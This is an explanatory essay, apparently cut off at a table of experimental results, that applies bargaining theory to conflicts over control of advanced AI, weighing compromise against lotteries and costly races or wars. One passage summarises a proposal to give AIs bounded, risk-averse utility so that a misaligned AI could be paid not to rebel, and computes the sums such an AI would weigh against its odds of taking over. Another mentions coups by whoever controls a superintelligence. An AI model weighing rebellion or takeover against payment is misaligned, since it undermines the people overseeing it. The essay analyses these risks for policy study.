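# Compromise over AI when the alternative is a costly contest, not a fair lottery

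## What the parties are choosing between

People disagree about what artificial intelligence should do, and the disagreement matters more as the technology grows stronger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person can. Superintelligence means a system that is far more capable than people. Some writers think that whoever controls the first such system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals and keep that position. If they are right, groups with different hopes for the future can make a deal, let chance decide, or fight for control. Bargaining theory, which economists and political scientists developed to study wages, lawsuits and wars, offers a way to compare these options.

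### Whose values

A principal here is any person, group, company or state whose values an AI might serve. People who work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its principals intend, have often written as if humanity were a single principal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) rejects that assumption. If "human values" means the preferences that every individual shares, there are effectively none, because people value conflicting things. The values everyone does accept, such as justice or welfare, are too coarse to guide an AI's actions. On this view, alignment has to involve negotiation among principals.

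Some of the conflicts are already public. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect humanity to hand some of its decisions to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same about human agency. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it. Hendrycks (2026) goes further in *Suicidal Compassion* and accuses utilitarians at AI companies, people who want as much well-being in the universe as possible, of imagining a cosmos full of blissful AIs and perhaps risking human extinction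 to get it. The dispute is partly about what such systems would be like, and in good part about what the future is for.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the quarrel will fade once people have superintelligent advisers to think it through with. Much present agreement is about things that are useful for almost any goal, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support curing diseases. But their aims could diverge if they had far more power over the world. The first might want beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, and the second would see little point in them.

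There are also more than two camps. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. The worked examples below use two parties because the arithmetic is simpler and the main points still hold. Having three or more parties adds a difficulty, because some of them may do better by making a separate deal without the others.

### Compromise, lottery and contest

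A compromise policy is an agreed way for the AI to act, or for its benefits to be divided, that gives each principal part of what it wants. The shares need not be equal. In an example from Forethought, a large group with ordinary tastes makes the Milky Way pleasant by common-sense standards, a small group of utilitarians takes all the other galaxies within reach, and each group gets nearly everything it could have hoped for. Sometimes the parties can share the same resources. If one side cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they can build a society whose members have both.

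A lottery gives the whole prize to one party at random, and two kinds are easy to confuse. In a costless lottery, each party has the same chance of winning as in a fight, but nobody destroys anything. In a fair lottery, the odds follow some standard of fairness, such as equal chances, regardless of each party's power. If A would beat B in four fights out of five, a costless lottery gives A an 80% chance, while a fair lottery might give A only 50%. Either kind works only if the loser accepts the result, which is one reason lotteries are rarely available.

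The remaining possibility is a contest, meaning any struggle for sole control of advanced AI that uses up or destroys value. Between companies this mostly means racing, which consumes money and talent. Companies can also clash with governments, as Anthropic did in 2026 over a smaller stake than sole control. It refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, citing mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and in February the US government designated it a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI, its main rival, had made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March, and in August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A narrower case was still pending. Even without violence, a disagreement about terms of use had led to half a year of penalties and litigation.

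Factions inside a country or a company could fight too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the prospect of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to subvert the existing political and military authorities. In the extreme case, one person commanding millions of AI systems could do this. The winner could then forcibly stop every other AI program and make its position permanent.

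The range is wider between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss an arms race between the United States and China, cyberattacks on a rival's AI program, strikes on its data centers, preventive war, and a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They do not treat all of these as likely. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival about to pull decisively ahead. Talk of a race is common in Washington, where President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.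 They add that the competitors may hurry so much that nobody controls the AI, an outcome that was not possible in older arms races.

Threats can also do damage, even among parties who intend to bargain. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Forethought points out that Bob may then consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

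### Some tools for comparing them

The standard way to compare a sure deal with a gamble is to calculate the gamble's expected utility. A utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome. The expected utility is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of a utility of 100 and a 50% chance of 0 has an expected utility of 50.

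The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that decision theorists call any list of outcomes and their probabilities a lottery, even when no one holds a drawing. A war is a lottery in this sense, which may be part of why it is easy to start out discussing a fight and end up analyzing a coin toss.

A party's utility need not be proportional to its resources. Suppose it is the square root of the party's share of a prize of 100. Then a share of 25 has a utility of 5 and the whole prize has a utility of 10, so the first quarter is worth as much to the party as the other three quarters together. Economists call such a utility function concave, because its graph flattens as the share grows.

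A party with concave utility is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure share to a gamble with the same average. If the party described above has an even chance of getting everything or nothing, its expected utility is half of 10, or 5, the same as its utility from a sure share of 25. The gamble's average share is 50, but its certainty equivalent, the sure share that the party values exactly as much as the gamble, is 25. For a risk-neutral party, whose utility rises in proportion to its share, the certainty equivalent would be 50.

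Philosophers disagree about whether a concave curve captures what people dislike about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to use a concave curve for both, and some philosophers count this against it. The difference matters less for bargaining, because both drinkers would accept less on average in return for certainty.

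A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* uses two farmers who each earn a payoff of 2 when both spray a toxic pesticide and 3 when both switch to a gentler method of pest control. Moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement. The test doesn't measure fairness. When only one farmer sprays, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1. This outcome is Pareto efficient because no available change would help either farmer without hurting the other, but the farmer who gets 1 might well consider it unfair. Similarly, a weak party can prefer a deal over AI to fighting and still have good reason to resent the deal.

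### Tomasik's race

The best illustration of the usual case for compromise is in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), where two ideologies race to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering dramatically, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. The winner can enforce its values over everything a civilization from Earth could ever reach.

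Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. They have equal resources, so each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected value of 50.

The welfarists then propose eliminating 60% of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects on which no large animal depends. They would keep some copies of everything for diversity and add lifelike robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as winning outright. If so, both sides get 60 for certain instead of an average of 50 from the race, so the deal is a Pareto improvement.

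The extra 10 points arise because each side can give up the things it cares about least. The numbers are already utilities, so there is no separate bonus for avoiding risk. Tomasik illustrates the gain with a curve of possible deals on which the ecologists' value is 100 − w²/100, where w is the welfarists' value. When the welfarists get their first 20 points, the ecologists lose only 4. An equal deal on this curve would be worth nearly 62 to each side, close to the 60 in the story.

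The terms of a compromise depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would reject any deal worth less than 80 to them. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. On the same curve, that deal gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik concedes that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid it.

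Some parties would gain nothing from such a deal. Suppose one faction wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, both are risk-neutral, and the first is twice as likely to win. Each values a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third exactly as much as the gamble, as Tomasik notes in a footnote. Forethought is similarly pessimistic about deals between parties that value every extra unit of resources equally and each want a very particular use of them. Parties can even prefer the gamble. If the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the matter in the universe produces only a quarter of the value that all of it would, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

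The weak point is the figure of 50, which Tomasik gets by multiplying 100 by one half. He subtracts nothing for sabotage, war, or resources spent in the race that the winner would later have wanted. The winner gets the full original prize, so although Tomasik writes of fighting for winner-takes-all, his central example compares compromise with a costless lottery. He does recognize elsewhere in the essay that fights are costly. He notes that two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury, and he cites the political scientist James Fearon, whose model of war gives such costs a central place.

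Leaving out the resources lost in fighting is harmless for the ecologists and welfarists, since counting them would only make their deal look better. It matters much more for parties like the paperclip and staple makers. Suppose A and B are risk-neutral and have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, which they can share only by dividing it. If fighting destroys none of the prize, each expects 50, and an even split gains them nothing. If fighting destroys 20% of it, the winner gets 80, each expects 40, and an even split leaves each 10 better off, even though their values and attitudes to risk are the same in both cases.

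*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a small model of an AI race that includes this kind of loss. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth 2 in its illustration, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. If losing is also worth 0 and each state is equally likely to win, a race with no risk of catastrophe is worth 1 to each, the same as the agreement. A 20% chance of catastrophe lowers the value of the race to 0.8.

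When the alternative to a deal is a contest that destroys value, rather than a fair lottery, the parties gain more from settling, and some who would otherwise have had no reason to settle now have one. But groups do fight, with great losses, over things they could have divided. An argument for compromise based on those losses has to explain why they so often fail to deter groups from fighting.

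## Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that an explanation of a war has to identify what kept the two sides from settling. Both sides know in advance that fighting will bring losses, so both would do better to agree beforehand to the outcome the fighting would produce. This is true even when the war is worth the losses to the side that starts it. Many scholars of war say that leaders weigh the likely losses, judge the prize worth them and take the gamble, but this does not explain why the two sides didn't settle.

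Fearon asks whether rational parties who bear their own costs could still end up fighting. He therefore sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, though he thinks both matter in practice. He begins by asking whether there is always some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting.

### Fearon's bargaining range

Fearon represents the issue in dispute as a line from 0 to 1. A point x on the line gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x, so A prefers a higher x and B a lower one. His example is territory. With AI, the line might represent shares of the world's computing power, or possible policies of a jointly owned system, ordered from B's favorite to A's. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes two nations that must choose such a policy. If they cannot agree, each may prefer to build its own AI, and the race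 that follows gives both less time to make their systems safe.

Suppose that they fight. A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole line, worth 1, while the loser gets 0. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, on the same scale. A's expected value from fighting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

and B's, by the same steps, is 1 − p − cB. These are their reservation values, the least that each will accept in a deal.

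If both parties are risk-neutral, a share x is worth x to A. A then prefers a deal to fighting when x is greater than p − cA. B prefers the deal when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently when x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any deal between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB. If fighting costs each side 0.1, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 for equal rivals, and from 0.7 to 0.9 when A has an 80% chance of winning. Making A stronger moves the range up without narrowing it, unless it would extend past 1.

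The costs in this model, cA and cB, are relative to what the parties stand to gain. If two states have little to win from each other, these costs are large even if a war would do hardly any damage. Control of superintelligence could have the opposite effect, because someone who thinks it will decide the whole future might treat a terrible war as a small cost. The range of acceptable deals is then narrow, but it still exists as long as the costs are above zero.

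Fearon also gives an example in which two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or pay $20 each to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each of them. Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare present the model as a reason to find war more surprising than intuition suggests.

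The result depends on three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, neither party loves risk, and the parties can divide the prize finely enough to reach a split within the range. Fearon doesn't think any of these is especially strong. Two states may estimate the probability differently, but if they are rational, they know that only one value can be correct. They therefore know that some deal would be better for both than fighting, even if they disagree about which deal that is. Leaders who enjoyed gambling on wars would tend to lose their states, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been such a leader. And states can often even out an awkward division with money or with concessions on another issue.

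### Anarchy and the hope of gain

In a well-known explanation of war, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in *Man, the State, and War* that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". States have no government above them that can punish the use of force, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Fearon accepts that anarchy makes fighting possible. But if fighting is costly however it turns out, the freedom to fight does not explain why anyone does it. The explanation still has to show how the lack of a government prevents an agreement.

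Some accounts of AI races have a similar gap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. States in the model value their lead over rivals, and safety work slows their progress, so a state that pauses alone falls behind. The model explains well what happens when each state chooses separately. But the best joint outcome involves more safety work than either state chooses on its own, so there should be an agreement that both prefer. The model doesn't explain why they can't make one, or why they wouldn't keep it.

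Fearon disputes another common explanation, that sides fight because both expect to gain. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who developed an influential formal version of it, held that war can be rational when each side expects more from fighting than from remaining at peace. Fearon replies that the relevant comparison is with the best available deal. If the equal rivals in the destructive contest hold none of the prize yet, each expects to gain 40 by competing but would get 50 from an even split.

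### When fighting damages the prize

In the $100 example, the two people pay for the fight out of their own pockets, and the winner still collects the full amount. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), fighting instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, so the winner gets only 1 − d. A's reservation value is then p(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d), which sum to 1 − d. The remaining d is what the parties save by not fighting. It is also the width of the bargaining range, so A's share can lie anywhere from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d.

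If two equally matched rivals, A and B, would destroy 20% of a prize worth 100 by fighting over it, they can agree on any split that gives A between 40 and 60. If A has an 80% chance of winning, the range is 64 to 84. Fearon's dollar example has a wider range, from 30 to 70, because each person pays $20 to fight, for a total loss of $40.

Powell's version also divides the losses differently. The stronger party loses more, on average, from damage to the prize because it is more likely to win what is left. In the contest where A has an 80% chance of winning, A's expected loss is 16 and B's is 4.

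The room for a deal over AI depends partly on whether a fight would destroy a fixed amount, such as a certain number of lives and dollars, or a fraction of the prize. As the prize grows, a fixed loss looks smaller beside it, but a fractional loss grows too. If haste makes the winner's AI less likely to work as intended, the winner risks losing the prize itself, and that loss grows with the stakes. People who believe that superintelligence would be immensely valuable would then have more to gain from a settlement.

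In this model, when both sides know each other's strength, a party satisfied with the present arrangement always prefers to concede enough to prevent a fight, however much that is. Suppose B holds 90 and A holds 10, but A would win a fight four times out of five. A expects 64 from fighting, so B has to give up 54 to keep the peace. B should do so, because it keeps 36, compared with the 16 it could expect from fighting. Powell sees this result as a weakness in explanations of war that rest on uncertainty alone, since states have sometimes fought opponents they understood well.

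### What risk aversion adds

These figures are for risk-neutral parties. Risk-averse parties will settle for less, and the square-root utility function from earlier shows how much less. The table gives the bargaining ranges for two equal rivals and a prize of 100. At each end of a range, one party is indifferent between the deal and the fight.

| Utility | Loss from fighting | Each rival's certainty equivalent | Range for A's share |
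|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | None | 50 | 50 only |
| Risk-neutral | 20% | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Square root | None | 25 | 25 to 75 |
| Square root | 20% | 20 | 20 to 80 |

In the last row, the winner has 80 left. The square root of 80 is about 8.94, so an even chance of winning has an expected utility of about 4.47. A sure share of 20 has the same utility, so A will accept anything above 20. B will too, so A can get at most 80.

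The calculation works for any utility function of the form x^a, where a is greater than 0 and no greater than 1. A value of 1 means risk neutrality, and 1/2 gives the square root. The expected utility of fighting is p(1 − d)^a. The certainty equivalent is the sure share whose utility equals that, and raising both sides to the power 1/a gives

p^(1/a)(1 − d)

as a fraction of the prize. For B, replace p with 1 − p.

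Risk aversion does not remove any deals that risk-neutral parties would accept. Fearon's proof sets the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of everything at 1. A risk-averse party's utility curve is concave, so it never falls below the straight line between those two points, and a share x has a utility of at least x. If a risk-neutral party prefers a share to fighting, a risk-averse party with the same costs in utility does too.

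The third row of the table matters for the usual argument for compromise because it shows that risk-averse parties have a wide range of deals to choose from even if fighting destroys nothing and the contest is no worse than a costless lottery. Only one party needs to be risk-averse for there to be deals that benefit both. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where both sides gain from the contract because the customer minds a risk that the insurer hardly minds. If A is risk-neutral, B has square-root utility and fighting destroys nothing, any share for A between 50 and 75 suits both.

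The two effects partly overlap. Destroying 20% of the prize widens the range by 20 points for risk-neutral rivals but by only 10 for rivals with square-root utility, because the second pair care less about losing the last fifth of the prize.

Risk aversion lowers the weaker side's reservation value by a larger proportion. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning and fighting destroys 20% of the prize. If both sides have square-root utility instead of being risk neutral, A's reservation value falls from 64% of the original prize to 51.2%, while B's falls from 16% to 3.2%. A could then demand almost 97% of the prize and still leave B better off than if they fought. A wide bargaining range makes peace easier to reach, but it can include very bad deals for the weaker side.

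With utility x^a, a party always wants the same proportion of the prize, however large the prize is. Other utility functions level off, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have one of these so that people could pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. The function is 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its risk aversion. Its value never rises above 1. If α is 0.01 and a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, the AI would trade an even chance of taking over for about $70 guaranteed. If it thinks people are only 51% likely to pay, it needs about $394, and if it considers victory more likely than getting paid, no payment is large enough. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of victory would want more than half the universe if it had any doubt about being paid.

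### Are the contenders risk-averse?

Fearon expects states to be cautious because leaders usually want to keep the territory and power they have. Forethought thinks risk aversion may be a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. But states have taken enormous risks. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites his estimate in arguing that competition makes actors more willing to risk extinction. Rendall and colleagues add that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They suspect policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though, which would make such a war less likely.

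These episodes are weaker evidence of leaders' attitudes to risk than they seem. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, points out that even a risk-averse leader will choose a dangerous course if the alternatives look bad enough. Kennedy may have hated the gamble but hated leaving the missiles in Cuba even more. O'Neill also sees signs of hindsight in the research, because scholars looking for risk-seeking leaders tend to pick decisions that failed, such as Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs, and pass over ones that succeeded, such as the blockade during the missile crisis.

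Companies' choices can be misread in the same way. Tomasik recounts that Groupon turned down Google's $5.75 billion offer in 2010, and that by 2012 the stock market valued it at less. Its owners may have liked the risk, or they may have made a reasonable estimate that turned out to be wrong. A large insurer is close to risk-neutral about a few million dollars because it can easily afford to lose them. That is poor evidence of how a company would treat a gamble with its own survival, which is closer to what a contest for sole control of AI would involve.

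Ideological movements probably vary the most. In an example from Tomasik, some people want only one immortal copy of themselves. Others want humanity to survive. Either wish would take a tiny share of the resources an advanced civilization could reach, so these people should prefer a guaranteed small share to a good chance of everything. But someone who wants as much happiness as possible may value the millionth galaxy as much as the first.

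Forethought gives a reason to expect the second attitude to be more common in a very rich world. People will satisfy the wants that are easily met, such as food and comfort, and spend the rest on wants that take far more to satisfy or can never be fully satisfied. Those might be altruistic, but they could also be ideological or selfish, like a wish for ever more shrines to oneself. Billionaires have a combined wealth of around $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, which is weak evidence against a shift to altruism.

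One person can have both attitudes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers it reasonably likely, though with great uncertainty, that people will value cosmic resources linearly, with each extra unit worth as much as the last. In its illustration, the utility of spending on basics such as food and shelter is the square root of the dollars spent, and each dollar spent on simulations of oneself adds 0.025. A third term, for goods that everyone values, is too small to matter here. The person spends the first $400 on basics, where each extra dollar adds more than 0.025, and the rest on simulations.

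The size of the gamble therefore matters a great deal. If the person has an even chance of $400 or nothing, the certainty equivalent is $100, half the average payoff. If the prize is $1 million, the certainty equivalent is $499,800, which is $200 below the average. The same person can be very cautious about small sums and almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are astronomically large.

If the contenders for advanced AI have aims with no natural limit, risk aversion will do little to widen the range of deals they all prefer to fighting. The share of the prize that fighting would destroy will still create such a range, so it is the more dependable argument for a deal.

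### How to measure the prize

A party can also be risk-averse on one scale and risk-seeking on another without any change in what it would choose. A concave curve shows that equal steps of a good add less and less utility, so concavity is meaningful only once someone has decided what counts as an equal step. O'Neill illustrates this with an investor who puts $10,000 away for ten years and whose utility is the annual interest rate raised to the power 3/2.

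Suppose this investor has an even chance of earning 10% or 30% a year. The investor prefers this gamble to a sure 20%, the average rate, which looks like a taste for risk. In dollars, the same gamble pays either about $25,900 or about $137,900 at the end, an average of $81,900. The investor would rather have a sure $70,000, and so is risk-averse when the outcomes are measured in dollars.

Control of AI has no obvious unit. One could measure it in chips, galaxies or months of lead over a rival, and the utility curve would look different for each. Fearon notes that risk attitudes are relative to some underlying measure. O'Neill does not object to Fearon's use of territory, which comes in equal units, but wonders what the conclusions about risk mean in disputes that lack such a scale.

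The parties would accept the same real deals whichever unit is used, but the unit changes how people explain why they accept them. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists gained from compromise because each could give up what it cared about least. If one measures the prize by the share of nature under each side's control, their utility is concave and the gain looks like risk aversion. If one measures it directly in utility, the gain comes from trade. Counting both would count the same benefit twice. O'Neill has an exam question that shows a similar mistake. A risk-averse person can choose a sure outcome with a utility of 100 or a gamble with an expected utility of 100. The person is indifferent because the utilities already include the dislike of risk, but students want to answer that the person takes the sure outcome.

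The bargaining range could be considerably smaller if states care about relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a state's utility as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much it minds the rival's strength. If two equal rivals are dividing 100 units of capability and a contest would destroy 20 of them, the range is 40 to 60 when ψ is 0, as before, and about 47 to 53 when ψ is 0.5. When ψ is 1, each state cares only about the gap between them, and the only acceptable share is 50. A fight would give each state an even chance of ending up 80 units ahead or 80 behind, so the expected gap is zero, the same as under an even split. The loss of 20 units therefore gives neither state a reason to accept less than half. Wars also kill people and could bring catastrophes that hurt both sides, so some range would remain, but it would be smaller than the destroyed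 capability suggests.

Whether a deal is better than racing also depends on how bad it is to lose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe, but acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather lose to other people than have AIs destroy them. In its illustration, an even race with no risk of catastrophe is worth 1, the same as an agreement. If defeat is worth 0.5 rather than 0, the race is worth 1.25, and the risk of catastrophe must reach 20% to bring that back down to 1.

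An analyst can't infer an attitude to risk from such numbers by placing defeat, agreement and victory at equal distances and looking at the shape of the curve, because nothing makes those distances equal. O'Neill criticizes Bueno de Mesquita's early work for doing this with defeat, peace and victory. If an analyst splits defeat into losing badly, losing and losing indecisively, the middle outcome changes, which can make a cautious state look reckless.

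O'Neill suggests a test for risk aversion that needs no scale. Suppose you would like both a sports car and a speedboat. You can take an even chance of both or neither, or you can get exactly one, decided by a coin toss. Either way, you have a 50% chance of getting the car and a 50% chance of getting the boat. If you prefer to be sure of one, you are risk-averse. The same test could apply to control over the military and economic uses of AI. If two equal rivals would each rather be sure of one than gamble on both, they will prefer taking one each to a coin toss for everything, even if fighting costs nothing.

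### Where in the range a deal falls

A bargaining range does not settle who gets what. Tomasik cites Fearon for the view that states should agree on a division roughly in line with each side's chance of winning. Under Fearon's assumptions, that division always lies in the range, but so do many others. If A has an 80% chance of winning and fighting would destroy 20% of the prize, the range for A's share is 64% to 84% of the prize. Dividing the prize in proportion to the chances of winning gives A 80%. If the parties each get what they would expect from fighting and split what peace preserves equally, A gets 74%.

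The side that makes the final offer can keep all the savings from avoiding a fight. In Powell's model, B makes the offer and knows how strong A is, so it offers A 64, the least that A will accept. If A made the final offer instead, it would demand 84. Each side's chance of winning a fight is the same in both cases.

In less one-sided talks, the parties may have trouble choosing among the possible deals. Suppose each side announces what it wants, and talks fail if the demands add up to more than the prize. Tomasik notes that any division inside the range can then be stable, because a party would give something away by asking for less and ruin the deal by asking for more. The parties need another reason to pick one division, and an equal split may appeal simply because it is obvious to both.

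A risk-averse party tends to get a worse deal. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a fight over a prize worth 100, and fighting would destroy 20% of it. If A is risk-neutral and B has square-root utility, A will accept no less than 40 and B no less than 20. The Nash bargaining solution gives A about 61.5 and B about 38.5, whereas two risk-neutral parties would split the prize evenly. B's fear of ending up with nothing makes a settlement easier to reach, but it also reduces B's share.

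Whether each side accepts a compromise also depends on what happens if talks fail. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) considers Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus, who were consuls together in 59 BC and disagreed bitterly. If they cannot agree, a random draw picks a policy, with equal chances for each. Suppose there are three policies, worth 100, 60 and 0 to Caesar and 0, 60 and 100 to Bibulus. The draw is worth about 53 to each of them, so both prefer to agree on the middle policy. Now suppose that failed talks lead instead to a fight that Caesar would win four times out of five and that destroys 20% of the winner's gains. Caesar expects 64 from the fight, so he rejects the middle policy, which is worth only 60 to him.

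A party can have bargaining power because of what it can offer the other side, apart from its ability to fight. In Tomasik's example, a paperclip maker has twice the power of a staple maker, so dividing resources in proportion to power gives the staple maker a third. If the staple maker finds a way to put paperclips inside its staples, it can offer to do so in return for a larger share, and both may be better off.

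Timing can also change the terms of a deal. The movement to reduce wild animal suffering is small, but Tomasik thinks it could grow much larger, and he would not want it to settle too early for too little. Other people might do better to bargain soon. Forethought points out that many could now get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear, meaning they value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Those wants may be much harder to satisfy in a compromise.

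Growth could make the parties less eager to fight over their shares. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses a logarithmic utility function, under which each doubling of a party's resources adds the same amount of utility. Raising a party's share from 50% to 90% multiplies its resources by 1.8 and adds about 0.59 to its utility, however large the total is. If the total grows a thousandfold and the party's share stays constant, its utility rises by about 6.9. A party that risked all of that growth to get the larger share would be risking a gain more than ten times as large as the one it sought. When growth is moderate, the temptation to grab more is still substantial.

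## Why a fair lottery is not what follows when talks fail

Fearon's proof that a deal exists assumes that the parties can divide the prize and are not risk-seeking. Disputes over AI could fail to meet both conditions. Two factions might disagree about something hard to split, such as which principles a single very powerful system will follow, and some people might prefer a gamble for everything to a guaranteed half. Powell argues that even then both sides would prefer a costless lottery to fighting.

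### The same odds without the damage

Suppose A and B cannot divide the prize. Fighting is still worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If they draw lots instead, and A has the same chance p of winning as in a fight, A expects p and B expects 1 − p. Both do better than by fighting whenever fighting would destroy anything. For the equal rivals in the earlier examples, drawing lots is worth 50 to each instead of 40.

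The fight can be much more complicated than a single battle. Powell lets the damage depend on who wins, so the fight might destroy a tenth of the prize if A wins and a third if B wins. The two sides can still hold a lottery that gives each result the same chance as the fight would, and keep what the fight would have destroyed. But they have to agree on those chances, and rivals often don't.

The argument also works for parties who love risk. Suppose each rival's utility is the square of its share, with the whole prize counting as 1. If the winner of a fight keeps 0.8 of the prize, winning has a utility of 0.64, and an even chance of winning is worth 0.32. A sure share of about 57% is worth the same. Each side demands at least that much, so no split will satisfy both. (If fighting destroyed more than about 29% of the prize, each would settle for less than half and an even split would work.)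 But a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each side, so both prefer it to fighting, because it lets them gamble without destroying any of the prize. The exception would be people who enjoy fighting for its own sake.

Fearon listed indivisible prizes as a third possible reason for rational parties to fight, after private information and commitment problems, though he found it the least convincing of the three. Other scholars have since given it more weight, using it to explain conflicts over sacred places and ethnic violence over territory. Powell replies that an indivisible prize cannot be the whole explanation, because the parties could have drawn lots for it. Something must have stopped them from holding the draw or from accepting its result.

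Fearon noted that lotteries can take the place of division. He reports that Mafia bosses seem to have avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to decide which family got which construction contract. Taking turns can work too. In 1870 a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and in principle the candidates could have alternated. Fearon doubts that anyone even proposed it, because alternating kings would have broken too many conventions for any country to accept. Domestic politics made the throne indivisible, and a government that let a coin toss decide who controls AI might have similar trouble explaining itself to its citizens.

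### The loser can fight anyway

War eliminates one side in Powell's model, whereas a coin toss with the same odds leaves the loser with all its forces. If equal rivals toss a coin for the whole prize and A loses, A can accept getting nothing or start a fight worth 40 to it. B would face the same choice if it lost. Both know this beforehand, so the toss does not settle the dispute unless something keeps the loser from fighting.

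Powell compares this to a dispute over a contract. Both parties can save on legal costs by going to an arbitrator, provided that their chances are about the same as in court. But if the loser can ignore the ruling or sue anyway, they have little reason to bother with arbitration. The same would be true of a lottery between two AI developers, because the loser would still have its chips, researchers and models and could keep using them.

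Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, tested how often people accept such a loss. They had 198 students play 30 rounds in fixed pairs. In each round, a fair coin flip provisionally assigned one player a prize of 100 experimental francs, worth $1. If both players accepted the result, the winner took the prize. If either refused, each could spend up to 100 francs competing for it. Neither player got back what they spent, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total spending.

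In theory, each player in this contest should spend 25. Each then expects to gain 25 (half the prize, minus the spending), so a player who has lost the flip should never accept the result. Playing more rounds should not change this, because everyone knows when the game will end. The loser of the last flip has nothing to gain by accepting it, so nobody can earn future cooperation by accepting the flip before it, and the same is true of every earlier round.

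The students did not behave this way. The experiment had three versions, and the table gives the results for rounds 5 to 29.

| Version | Pairs that used the flip | Losers who accepted it | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair had to see a free flip | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Players could choose a free flip | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Players could choose a flip that cost each of them 5 francs | 26% | 78% | 20% |

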